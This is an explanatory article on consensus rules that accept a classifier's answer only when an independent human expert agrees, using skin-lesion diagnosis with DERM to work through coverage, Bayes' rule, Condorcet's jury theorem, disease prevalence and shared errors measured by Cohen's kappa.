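# Accepting a classifier's answer when a human expert agrees, and when agreement signals reliability

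## What does a consensus rule do with a model's answer?

A consensus rule accepts a model's answer only when a human expert, judging the same case separately, gives the same answer. If they differ, the rule withholds the answer or passes the case to someone else. Doctors compared their judgments with each other's in a similar way long before they had models to check. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites European Union guidelines that recommend two independent radiologists for each screening mammogram, and describes similar practices in diagnosing breast tissue and skin cancer.

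In the more common arrangement, AI-as-advisor, the human sees the model's answer and then makes the final decision. The same group (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) argues in *Beyond AI advice* that the weakness of this arrangement is that people have to tell good advice from bad and often cannot. Under a consensus rule, the expert only has to answer the original question. How much trust a match deserves depends on how accurate the expert and the model are and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

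### The classifier, the expert and the handing over of cases

A classifier is a model that assigns each case one label from a fixed set, usually with a confidence score. DERM, made by the company Skin Analytics, is a classifier used to assess whether a mole or other skin lesion is malignant. According to NICE, the institute that assesses medical technologies for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software returns one of seven labels, ranging from melanoma to benign. A benign label takes the patient off the urgent cancer pathway, while a label of cancer or pre-cancer sends the images to an NHS dermatologist.

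The human expert who judges the same case can also make mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), twelve board-certified dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles using images alone. They got 65.0% right, while the classifier got 81.9%. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study by Anriot and colleagues in which experts with more than ten years of experience did better than a modern model, though the model did better than readers with less than three.

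An expert may also know things that the classifier does not, such as the patient's history. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, build this into their formal account of deferral, which means handing the decision on a case to someone other than the classifier. In their set-up a separate function, the rejector, looks at the classifier's input *x* and chooses who will answer. If all errors cost the same and asking the expert costs nothing extra, the best rejector defers whenever

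max over *y* of P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*),

where *Y* is the true label and *M* the expert's answer. In words, it defers when the classifier's best label is no more likely to be right than the expert is. The rejector makes this choice before anyone has asked the expert, so it works with the expert's probable accuracy on such cases and never with the expert's actual answer. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, stress that under deferral either the classifier or the human predicts. A consensus rule needs both.

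Abstention means that the classifier gives no answer because its confidence is too low. In the classic version, which dates to Chow's work in 1970, an error has a penalty of 1 and an unanswered case has a fixed penalty *c*, so the classifier answers only if it is at least 1 − *c* confident. If *c* is 0.1, it abstains below 90%. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. The case may be ambiguous, as when malignant and benign lesions look alike in the image and more training data of the same kind would not separate them. Or it may be novel, such as a lesion on a body site absent from the training images.

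Two measures, coverage and accuracy given agreement, describe how well a consensus rule works. Coverage is the share of cases in which the rule accepts an answer instead of passing the case on. Accuracy given agreement is the share of agreed answers that are correct. A rule can score well on one measure and badly on the other, so neither is enough to judge it.

### The rule, step by step

The classifier first turns the image into a label. Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the lesion is labeled malignant. This choice affects whether the rule finds agreement. A lesion with a score of 0.4 is labeled benign under a threshold of 0.5 and malignant under 0.3, so the same dermatologist's opinion can agree with the classifier in one clinic and disagree with it in another. Berger and colleagues note that a threshold of zero labels every image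 malignant.

The expert then judges the same lesion without seeing the classifier's label. The order does not matter as long as neither judgment influences the other. The basic rule compares only the two labels, so a match counts the same whether the dermatologist was nearly sure or almost guessing.

It is obvious what counts as a match when there are only two labels, but DERM has seven. If the classifier's answer is melanoma and the dermatologist's is squamous cell carcinoma, the diagnoses differ, but both mean the patient needs urgent attention. Whoever sets up the rule has to decide beforehand whether the labels must match or only the action that follows from them.

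On a match the rule accepts the answer, and nobody looks at the case again. On a mismatch, several continuations are possible:

- The rule gives no answer. This suits work in which one can drop a case, such as labelling images for a data set. A patient still needs a decision, so in a clinic "no answer" in practice means a biopsy or an appointment.
- The same expert decides. If the expert's first answer simply stands, this is the human-preferred rule. If the expert looks again with the classifier's label in view, the disputed cases become a form of AI-as-advisor.
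- A second expert decides, as tie-breaker. The paper *Confirmation trees* proposed this version and tried it on malignant skin lesions; Berger and colleagues study it under the name hybrid confirmation tree. At least one human has approved every final answer.

Health services also use a one-sided version of the rule. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Leicestershire evaluation of DERM in which a clinician gave a "second read" only to lesions the classifier had labelled benign. If the clinician agreed, the assessment ended. Lesions labelled malignant went straight to a hospital dermatologist. This makes sense where missing a cancer is far worse than arranging a needless appointment, because only a benign label, which is dangerous if wrong, then needs confirming. However, it makes the second judgment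 less independent, since the clinician can infer the classifier's label from being sent the lesion.

The second read also prevents the discharge of many cases that DERM classifies as non-malignant. In Birmingham, DERM classified 31% of all cases as non-malignant, and 18.7% were discharged after the second read. In West Suffolk, the figures were 21.6% and 10.7%.

### Four outcomes for 1,000 lesions

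Suppose a classifier and an expert each assign one of two labels to 1,000 lesions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the lesions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Only the classifier is right on 16%, and only the expert is right on the remaining 16%.

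| Outcome | Lesions | Consensus rule | Human-preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | accepts a right answer | right |
| Only the expert right | 160 | passes the case on | right |
| Only the classifier right | 160 | passes the case on | wrong |
| Both wrong | 40 | accepts a wrong answer | wrong |

The consensus rule accepts 680 answers and leaves 320 undecided, a coverage of 68%. Of the accepted answers, 640 (94%) are right, although neither the classifier nor the expert exceeds 80% alone. Accuracy is higher because the rule excludes the 320 disputed lesions, not because either party has become more accurate. Those lesions are hard to settle from the labels alone, because the expert is right on exactly half of them.

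The human-preferred rule gives an answer in all 1,000 cases, and 800 of those answers are right. The expert alone would also get 800 right, because the rule uses the expert's answer whether or not the classifier agrees. The classifier changes no answers and can at most mark 320 of them as doubtful.

The table has no column for abstention because it does not include the classifier's confidence. Abstention uses that confidence to withhold lesions before any human looks, and it may withhold some from all four rows. In the melanoma study by Maron and colleagues, the classifier's average confidence, on a scale from 0% to 100%, was 74.5% where both parties were right, 65.4% where only the classifier was right, 32.9% where only the dermatologist was right, and 35.8% where both were wrong. A confidence threshold in that study would have roughly separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong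 ones, whatever the dermatologist thought. A consensus rule depends on whether the dermatologist agrees with the classifier, so the two rules withhold different lesions.

For accuracies other than 80%, the expected share of matches under independence is

*p*<sub>E</sub> · *p*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>),

with *p*<sub>E</sub> for the expert's accuracy and *p*<sub>C</sub> for the classifier's. Two of the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed in *Beyond AI advice* allow a quick check. On the sentiment of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the model 84%, which predicts mismatches on 24% of cases; the observed rate was 22%. On spotting fake hotel reviews the figures were 51% and 87%, which predicts 49%, and 49% is what they found. The hotel reviews show how a weak expert drains coverage. Someone who guesses between two labels will contradict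 even an excellent classifier half the time.

Real results are less symmetrical than the worked example. The next table scales two sets of them to 1,000 cases. The melanoma column comes from Maron and colleagues and uses the answers dermatologists gave before they saw the classifier's. The last column is calculated by subtraction from three averages in *Beyond AI advice*: the AI was right in 77% of all cases, disagreed with the human and was right in 21%, and disagreed with the human and was wrong in 13%.

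| Outcome | Worked example | Melanoma study | Ten data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 550 | about 560 |
| Only the human right | 160 | 100 | about 130 |
| Only the classifier right | 160 | 270 | about 210 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 80 | about 100 |

In both sets of results, the classifier is right in most of the disagreements, but the human-preferred rule would accept the human's answer. Both sets also have at least twice as many cases in the bottom row as the worked example. Lower accuracy explains much of this difference. At the accuracies in the melanoma study, independent errors alone would put about 63 lesions in that row, a share within the reported interval for the observed one (5.5% to 10.4%).

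### The cases that agreement cannot catch

When there are only two labels, a classifier and a dermatologist who are both wrong always give the same answer. A consensus rule therefore cannot distinguish the 40 lesions on which both are wrong from the 640 on which both are right. If both call a melanoma benign, the rule accepts that answer and the patient goes home. Changing how the rule handles disagreements cannot correct these errors.

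With more than two labels, a consensus rule can catch some cases where the classifier and the expert are both wrong, because their wrong answers can differ. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists mostly mistook some melanomas for actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous patch of sun-damaged skin. If a classifier had called the same lesions benign moles, the disagreement would have flagged them. But the study also found that dermatologists did worse on images that the neural networks had misclassified, and identified none of the basal cell carcinomas among them. According to the study, the most likely reason is that the images themselves are hard.

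The expert's confidence also does little to reveal when the expert and the classifier are both wrong. In the melanoma study, the dermatologists' average confidence was 62.3% in those cases and 67.9% when both were right.

Routine use also doesn't reveal how many such cases there are. Walton and colleagues report that in the Leicestershire evaluation, nobody checked the lesions with two benign readings against a biopsy or any other reference standard, and the analysis counted the dermatologist's reading as correct. This leaves the bottom row of the table empty by definition. To fill it in, someone has to establish the truth for a sample of agreed cases, which otherwise get no further review.

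### A human judgment on every case

A consensus rule also saves less work than its coverage suggests. In the worked example, the expert must judge all 1,000 lesions before the rule can accept the 680 answers that match. If a second expert breaks ties, the average number of human readings per case is 1 plus the chance of a mismatch, here 1 + 0.32 = 1.32. Abstention and deferral need a human only for the cases that the classifier does not answer.

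Walton and colleagues estimate that DERM, used without a dermatologist, could discharge about half of the lesions it can assess, but would wrongly discharge a malignant one in just under 1% of cases. Adding a second read gives up much of the resulting saving. By NICE's figures, an assessment with DERM costs £30, and a review by the company's second-read dermatologist adds £17. NHS England's guidance of December 2025, quoted in Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and lets them drop it once they have confidence in how the system runs locally. Skin Analytics sells DERM and has an interest in hospitals using it without a second read.

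## How much more reliable is an answer that both give?

Having an expert read every case costs money, so it matters how much more reliable an answer is when the expert and the classifier agree. Counting lesions in the worked example showed that 94% of the agreed answers were correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the corresponding figure for any pair of expert and classifier accuracies and makes its assumptions explicit.

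### Deriving accuracy given agreement

Before the expert has judged a lesion, the chance that the classifier's answer is right is simply the classifier's accuracy, *p*<sub>C</sub>. The new evidence is that the expert gives the same answer. Bayes' rule compares how probable this evidence is if the classifier is right with how probable it is if the classifier is wrong:

P(right | agree) = *p*<sub>C</sub> · P(agree | right) / [*p*<sub>C</sub> · P(agree | right) + (1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>) · P(agree | wrong)],

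where "right" and "wrong" refer to the classifier's answer. So far this holds for any number of labels and for any pattern of errors.

With two labels, the expert can agree with a right answer only by being right, and with a wrong answer only by being wrong too. If the errors are independent, the first has probability *p*<sub>E</sub>, the expert's accuracy, and the second has probability 1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>. The formula becomes

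accuracy given agreement = *p*<sub>E</sub> *p*<sub>C</sub> / [*p*<sub>E</sub> *p*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)].

The numerator is the share of cases that both get right, and the denominator is the coverage. If the classifier and the expert are each right 80% of the time, the result is 0.64 / 0.68, or 94.1%.

The same result is easier to handle as odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

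odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of agreement, which is how often the expert agrees when the classifier is right divided by how often the expert agrees when the classifier is wrong. Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, or 94.1%, as before. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a set of votes supports a verdict, and points out that the ratio does not depend on how probable the verdict was beforehand.

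This separation also lets us use starting odds for a single lesion. If the classifier's confidence scores are trustworthy and its score for one lesion is 60%, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and agreement raises them to 6 to 1, or 86%. With a score of 95%, agreement raises the probability to almost 99%. Both results assume that the expert is as accurate on lesions the classifier is unsure about as on the others, which may well be false.

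### When a match counts for something

Agreement should raise confidence in the classifier's answer only if the likelihood ratio is above 1. At exactly 1, agreement should leave confidence unchanged. Below 1, it should lower confidence, because the expert is more likely to agree with the classifier when it is wrong than when it is right.

With two labels and independent errors, the ratio is *p*<sub>E</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>), which is above 1 exactly when the expert is right more than half the time. The next table holds the classifier's accuracy at 80% and varies the expert's.

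| Expert's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Accuracy given agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 72.7% | 44% |
| 50% | 1 | 80.0% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 85.7% | 56% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 90.3% | 62% |
| 80% | 4 | 94.1% | 68% |
| 90% | 9 | 97.3% | 74% |

An expert who is barely better than chance satisfies the condition but adds very little reliability. On the fake hotel reviews, people were close to guessing. If their errors were independent of the model's, accuracy among the agreed answers would be only 87.4%, compared with 87% for the model alone.

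Berger and colleagues write that agreement indicates a correct answer as long as the individual judges are better than chance. But a match raises confidence in the classifier even if only the expert beats chance, because the classifier's accuracy does not appear in the ratio. If a classifier is right 30% of the time and an expert 80%, a match raises the chance that the classifier is right from 30% to 63%. The same match lowers the chance that the expert is right from 80% to 63%. Agreed answers are more accurate than either party alone only if both beat chance.

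If neither the classifier nor the expert does better than chance, their agreement does not make an answer more reliable, however often they agree. Philosophers who study testimony have proved more generally that two independent reports cannot jointly raise the probability of a claim if neither affects it alone. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that these proofs do not apply when the reports also agree on incidental details. For a lesion, such a detail might be which patch looks suspicious. The basic consensus rule compares only labels, so it does not use these details.

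The likelihood ratio can also be calculated directly from counts, without assuming independent errors. In the melanoma study, scaled to 1,000 cases, the dermatologists agreed with 550 of the classifier's 820 right answers (67%) and 80 of its 180 wrong ones (44%). The ratio is therefore about 1.5, and agreement raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. With independent errors and the same accuracies, it would have risen to 89%. Across the ten reanalysed data sets, the averages give a ratio of about 1.7 and a rise in accuracy from 77% to 85%. Both gains are smaller than the 14 points in the worked example, largely because the humans were right less than 80% of the time.

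The derivation does not require the second judge to be human. In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) accept an answer when enough small models in a group agree on it, and otherwise pass the case to a larger model.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of independent judges voting on the same question goes back to Condorcet's *Essai sur L'Application de L'Analyse à la Probabilité des Décisions* (1785). His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority. If the members' errors are independent and each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to choose the right answer, and the chance of a right answer approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority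 is right 89.6% of the time.

The theorem gives the chance of a correct majority before anyone has voted. Someone who applies a consensus rule has the votes already and wants to know how far to trust them. Condorcet had a formula for this too. If *h* judges vote for an answer and *k* against it, each with accuracy *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

*p*<sup>*h*−*k*</sup> / [*p*<sup>*h*−*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*h*−*k*</sup>].

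When two equally accurate judges agree, *h* is 2 and *k* is 0, so the probability that their answer is correct is *p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

The formula depends only on the margin, *h* − *k*, which is the number of votes for minus the number against. List illustrates this odd result with two juries, one that votes 12 to 0 for guilt and another that votes 507 to 493. If all the jurors are equally accurate, each vote against cancels one vote in favour, so the second verdict is more reliable because its margin is 14 and the first jury's is 12.

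The margin also matters in the hybrid confirmation tree, where a second expert breaks ties. When the classifier and the first expert agree, the margin is 2. When they disagree, the second expert's vote makes it two to one, a margin of 1, so the answer is no more reliable than one person's opinion. If the classifier and both experts are each right 80% of the time, the agreed answers are right 94.1% of the time and the tie-broken ones 80% of the time. The average over all cases is 89.6%, the same as for the three-person majority. A hospital that stores only the final label can't tell which answers have a 6% risk of error and which have a 20% risk.

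Condorcet's assumptions that judges err independently and that each beats chance are demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring independent errors from a lack of mutual influence. Judges who never speak to each other may still share misleading evidence, as when a blurred photograph misleads both a dermatologist and a classifier. One can try to fix this by treating sharp and blurred photographs separately, so that the shared cause no longer varies within each group. But on the blurred ones, both parties might be wrong more often than right, which would violate the assumption that each beats chance. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension, because accounting for more shared causes makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that everyone is competent in every situation.

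The formula also treats the judges' accuracy as known. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, instead start by treating all possible accuracies as equally likely. The size of the jury then matters as well as the margin, because the votes are evidence about the jurors' accuracy. For example, a split of 507 to 493 suggests that they are close to guessing. A single match between one expert and one classifier gives almost no evidence about their accuracy, so it has to be estimated from past cases, and mistakes in those estimates affect the calculated reliability of the agreed answer. If an expert believed to be right 80% of the time is really right 70% of the time, the error rate among the agreed answers is 9.7% instead of 5.9%.

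### More than two labels

With more than two labels, two wrong answers can differ, and this makes agreement much stronger evidence. Write *s* for the chance that the two answers are the same, given that both are wrong. If classifier and expert go wrong independently of each other, accuracy given agreement is

*p*<sub>E</sub> *p*<sub>C</sub> / [*p*<sub>E</sub> *p*<sub>C</sub> + *s* (1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)].

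With two labels, *s* = 1, which gives the earlier formula. With *K* labels and errors spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong labels, *s* = 1/(*K* − 1).

With ten labels and both parties 80% accurate, both are still wrong on 40 lesions in 1,000, but they give the same wrong label on only 4 or 5 of them. The other 35 or so become disagreements, which the rule passes on. This makes 99.3% of the agreed answers right, but coverage falls slightly, from 68% with two labels to 64.4%. Most of the improvement comes with the first few extra labels. Three labels give 97.0%, and seven, the number that DERM returns, would give 99.0%.

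With more labels, an expert can be less accurate and still be useful. If errors are spread evenly, the likelihood ratio is above 1 whenever the expert's accuracy exceeds 1/*K*. Agreement from an expert who is right half the time adds no information when there are two labels, but with seven it has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability that an 80% accurate classifier is right to 96%. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a matching extension of the jury theorem in 2001, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. When a group picks the answer with the most votes out of several, each member only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time.

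All of this assumes that wrong answers are scattered, which is rarely true in diagnosis because some conditions look alike and people confuse them with each other far more often than with anything else. Suppose that every lesion type has one lookalike, and that both the classifier and the expert always choose it when they are wrong. Then *s* is 1 again and accuracy given agreement falls back to 94.1%, even with ten labels. If each chooses the lookalike in 70% of errors and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight wrong labels, two wrong answers match about half the time (0.7² + 8 × 0.0375² ≈ 0.50). Accuracy given agreement is then 97.0%, the same as for three labels with scattered errors.

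For example, the dermatologists mostly took certain melanomas for actinic keratosis. If a classifier tends to make the same mistake, a match on "actinic keratosis" deserves much less trust than a match on a label that neither is prone to give by mistake. This can happen even if neither copies the other and they don't tend to fail on the same photographs, as long as they tend to mistake melanoma for the same condition when they miss it. If they tend to mistake it for different lookalikes, they will disagree in nearly all the cases where both are wrong.

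The definition of a match has a similar effect. If a clinic compares only the recommended action, urgent or not urgent, there are only two labels again. Coverage rises, but two wrong answers are also more likely to match.

### Rare conditions

The formulas so far use one accuracy for each party, averaged over all cases. Medicine normally uses two. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader calls negative. List's analysis allows for a similar difference, since a juror may recognise innocence more easily than guilt. It also includes the probability of guilt before anyone has voted, which Condorcet's formula leaves out. For a medical condition, this is the prevalence, the share of patients who have it.

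Suppose that 1% of patients have a condition, and that the classifier and the expert each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth. Among patients with the condition, a miss by one then does not change the chance of a miss by the other, and the same is true of false alarms among patients without it. The next table applies these assumptions to 100,000 patients.

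| Result | With the condition (1,000) | Without it (99,000) | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 640 | 990 | 39.3% |
| Both say negative | 40 | 80,190 | 99.95% |
| They differ | 320 | 17,820 | – |

When the classifier and the expert both say positive, they are right only about 39% of the time. When both say negative, they miss the condition in 40 of 80,230 patients, about 1 in 2,000. They agree completely either way, and their skill doesn't change.

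This happens because the healthy group is so large. Each reader raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in ten, and both do so for one in a hundred. Among 99,000 healthy patients, that makes 990 shared false alarms, more than the 640 patients whom both correctly identify. The odds of having the condition start at 1 to 99. Each positive reading multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so two readings multiply them by 64, giving odds of 64 to 99.

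Agreement makes both positive and negative answers much more reliable, but only the negative ones end up reliable enough to act on without further checks. A single positive reading would be right only 7.5% of the time, and a second positive reading multiplies that figure by about five. A single negative reading would be wrong about 1 time in 450. Three independent positive readings would be right 84% of the time, and it takes four to get above 95%.

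A low prior probability does not always make an answer this unreliable. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) gives the example of a fair lottery. Any particular ticket is very unlikely to win, yet a witness who reports the winning number is no less credible, because the number is improbable only in being so specific. The same holds for the ten labels in the previous example if they are equally common and errors are evenly spread. Each label has a prior probability of 10%, but an 80% classifier is still right 80% of the times it gives that label. A rare disease is different because the false alarms from a huge healthy group all fall on the one rare label. McGrew adds that when a report does make a witness less credible, agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" credibility. In the table, agreement restores part of it, raising the probability that the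 answer is right from 7.5% to 39%.

A single figure for accuracy given agreement would hide the problem. Over both labels together, 98.7% of the agreed answers in this example are right, and the simple two-label formula gives almost the same number when each party's overall accuracy is 89.9%. That number is correct, but it averages about 80,000 agreed negatives with fewer than 2,000 agreed positives, so it is a poor guide for a patient with two positive readings. Accuracy given agreement therefore needs a separate figure for each label. A clinic could reasonably let an agreed negative end the assessment while treating an agreed positive only as grounds for a biopsy or another test.

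Those figures also depend on how common the condition is among the patients. If the same classifier and expert worked in a referral clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, their agreed positives would be right 88% of the time. About 1 in 183 of their agreed negatives would be wrong, roughly eleven times the earlier rate. A hospital that adopted the rule based on results from general practice would therefore underestimate the reliability of its agreed positives and overestimate that of its agreed negatives.

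## What if the human and the classifier make the same mistakes?

Most of the gains calculated so far assume independent errors, but real errors are rarely independent. In the worked example with two labels, the classifier and the expert are both wrong on only 40 of 1,000 lesions if their errors are independent. Suppose they share more mistakes while each is still right 80% of the time. Each additional shared mistake then turns two disagreements into agreements, one right and one wrong. Because only half of these added agreements are right, coverage rises but accuracy given agreement falls.

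### Where shared mistakes come from

Some lesions are harder than others, and that alone makes errors coincide more often. Suppose the classifier and the expert are each right on 95% of 500 easy lesions and 65% of 500 hard ones. Both still average 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they are now both wrong on about 62 lesions instead of 40, nearly all of them hard, and accuracy given agreement falls from 94.1% to 91.4%. If every lesion were equally hard, the expert would be no more likely to err on the lesions the classifier got wrong than on the others.

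A classifier and an expert who see the same photograph also lack the same information. If a mole has doubled in size since spring, neither can tell that from the photograph, however skilled they are. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly reports that models that shared highly predictive inputs made similar errors on a set of Californian housing data. An expert who examines the patient in person should therefore be a better check on the classifier than an equally accurate one who sees only the photograph.

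A classifier can also learn its mistakes from experts. If the dermatologists who labelled its training images tended to call an early form of melanoma benign, the classifier will learn to do the same. The classifier and an expert with similar training will then usually give the same wrong answer, perhaps with high confidence, whereas on an ordinary hard case, where both are unsure, they may disagree or get the answer right. Training on biopsy results instead of experts' opinions removes this source of shared mistakes, but not the others.

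The reference standard is the source of the "true" labels in an evaluation, and a biased one hides mistakes that the classifier and the expert share. Suppose the classifier and the expert agree on 840 lesions and are both wrong on 120 of them, but the panel that sets the true labels makes the same mistake on 60 of the 120. The evaluation then counts 780 of the agreed answers as right (92.9%), when only 720 are (85.7%). The Leicestershire evaluation of DERM always counted the dermatologist's reading as correct, so it couldn't detect any of the mistakes that DERM and the dermatologist shared.

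For some questions, human opinion is the only possible standard. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested whether models group colours and objects as people do. In two of their four tasks, the model picks the odd one out of three items, and the correct answer is the item people chose. That standard makes sense in a study of perception, but in diagnosis it would mark the classifier correct whenever it repeated the expert's mistake.

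### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what independent errors would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of cases on which the two judges are both right or both wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if their errors are independent. With two labels, these are the observed and expected rates of agreement. In the example with easy and hard lesions, the judges agree on 72.5% of cases instead of the expected 68%, so kappa is 0.045 / 0.32, or 0.14. In the melanoma study by Maron and colleagues, the two judges agreed on 63% of cases instead of the expected 59.6%, so kappa is about 0.08.

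*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the name "error consistency" for kappa calculated this way, from whether each judge is right or wrong. Researchers more commonly calculate kappa from the labels themselves, which can give a very different result. If both labels are equally common and two judges with independent errors are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of cases. The label version compares this with the 50% expected if both judges assigned labels at random, and gives a kappa of 0.36 even though the errors are independent. The error version gives 0. The examples below all use the error version.

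Athreya and Malladi show that error consistency is a rescaled covariance, so it is high when a model tends to be right on the items most people get right and wrong on the items most people get wrong. Suppose two judges are always right on 60% of the lesions and guess blindly on the other 40%. Each is then 80% accurate, and their error consistency (kappa) is 0.375. No pair with that accuracy can have a higher kappa if each judge does at least as well as a coin toss on every lesion and only the lesion's difficulty links their errors. If two judges with 80% accuracy have a kappa of 0.5, then either some lesions look so much like something else that at least one judge is usually wrong about them, or one judgment has influenced the other.

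### The opinion-leader model

Berger and colleagues use an opinion-leader model, based on 1983 work by Grofman and colleagues, to study how shared errors affect the hybrid confirmation tree. One judge, the leader, decides first. The other, the follower, copies the leader's answer with probability α and otherwise answers independently. Berger and colleagues treat the first human as the leader and both the classifier and the second human as followers. Copying in the model represents any cause of shared mistakes, so the followers need not actually copy the leader.

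If the leader's accuracy is *p*<sub>L</sub>, the follower's is *p*<sub>F</sub>, and their kappa is κ, then the copy probability is

α = κ · [*p*<sub>L</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>F</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>)*p*<sub>F</sub>] / [2*p*<sub>L</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>)].

When the follower does not copy, its accuracy has to be

*p*′ = (*p*<sub>F</sub> − α*p*<sub>L</sub>) / (1 − α)

so that its overall accuracy still comes out at *p*<sub>F</sub>. The follower's chance of being right then depends on the leader:

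P(follower right | leader right) = α + (1 − α)*p*′

P(follower right | leader wrong) = (1 − α)*p*′.

Copying gives the follower a right answer when the leader is right, but when the leader is wrong, the follower can be right only by not copying. The follower's chance of being right is exactly α higher when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

When both judges are equally accurate, the fraction in the first formula equals 1, so the copy probability is kappa. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this holds for Cohen's kappa in general. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.5 behave as if one, the follower, copied the other, the leader, on half of the cases. The follower is right 90% of the time when the leader is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 40% of the time when the leader is wrong (0.5 ×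 0.8). Both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. They agree more often than independent judges would (84% of cases instead of 68%), but fewer of the agreed answers are right (85.7% instead of 94.1%).

The next table repeats this calculation for other values of kappa, again with 1,000 cases and two judges who are each 80% accurate.

| Kappa | Both right | Both wrong | Coverage | Accuracy given agreement |
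|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 40 | 68% | 94.1% |
| 0.25 | 680 | 80 | 76% | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 720 | 120 | 84% | 85.7% |
| 0.75 | 760 | 160 | 92% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80.0% |

A high agreement rate is therefore no evidence of reliability, because two mediocre judges who make the same mistakes can agree as often as two skilled ones. A clinic might find that its dermatologist and its classifier agree on 84% of lesions. If their errors were independent and their accuracies equal, each would be right 91% of the time, and 99% of their agreed answers would be right. But in the third row of the table, the agreement rate is also 84%, and one agreed answer in seven is wrong.

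A tie-breaker is also less reliable when the two human experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the classifier's errors are independent of the first expert's, but the two experts have a kappa of 0.5, and all three are 80% accurate. When the first expert wrongly contradicts the classifier, the second expert is right only 40% of the time. Across all disagreements between the classifier and the first expert, the tie-breaker is right 65% of the time, compared with 80% if the experts' errors were independent. The same dependence would also make a vote among three humans less accurate, and Berger and colleagues include it in their model of both methods.

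### When agreement lowers confidence

In the table, agreement never makes an answer less reliable than the classifier's alone, though it adds nothing when kappa is 1. This holds whenever the human and the classifier are equally accurate, do better than chance, and choose between two labels. If one is much more accurate than the other, shared mistakes can make the answers they agree on less reliable than the classifier's alone.

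A classifier might be right on 95% of 1,000 cases and an expert on 70%, with both wrong on the same 40 cases.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 690 | 260 |
| Classifier wrong | 10 | 40 |

The expert and the classifier agree on 730 cases, and 690 of those answers, or 94.5%, are right. The classifier alone is right 95% of the time, so agreement slightly lowers the chance that its answer is correct, although it raises the expert's chance of being right from 70% to 94.5%. The classifier is right in 260 of the 270 disagreements, or 96%. A rule that accepts its answer only when the expert agrees would therefore send its more reliable answers for review.

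This happens because the expert makes many mistakes that the classifier does not, while most of the classifier's mistakes are on cases that the expert also gets wrong. A disagreement then usually means that the expert is wrong. The expert agrees with 73% of the classifier's right answers (690 of 950) and 80% of its wrong ones (40 of 50), so the likelihood ratio of agreement is 0.91. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 15 of the 1,000 cases, and 97.8% of the agreed answers would be right. At these accuracies, agreement lowers confidence in the classifier once the two share more than about 36 mistakes.

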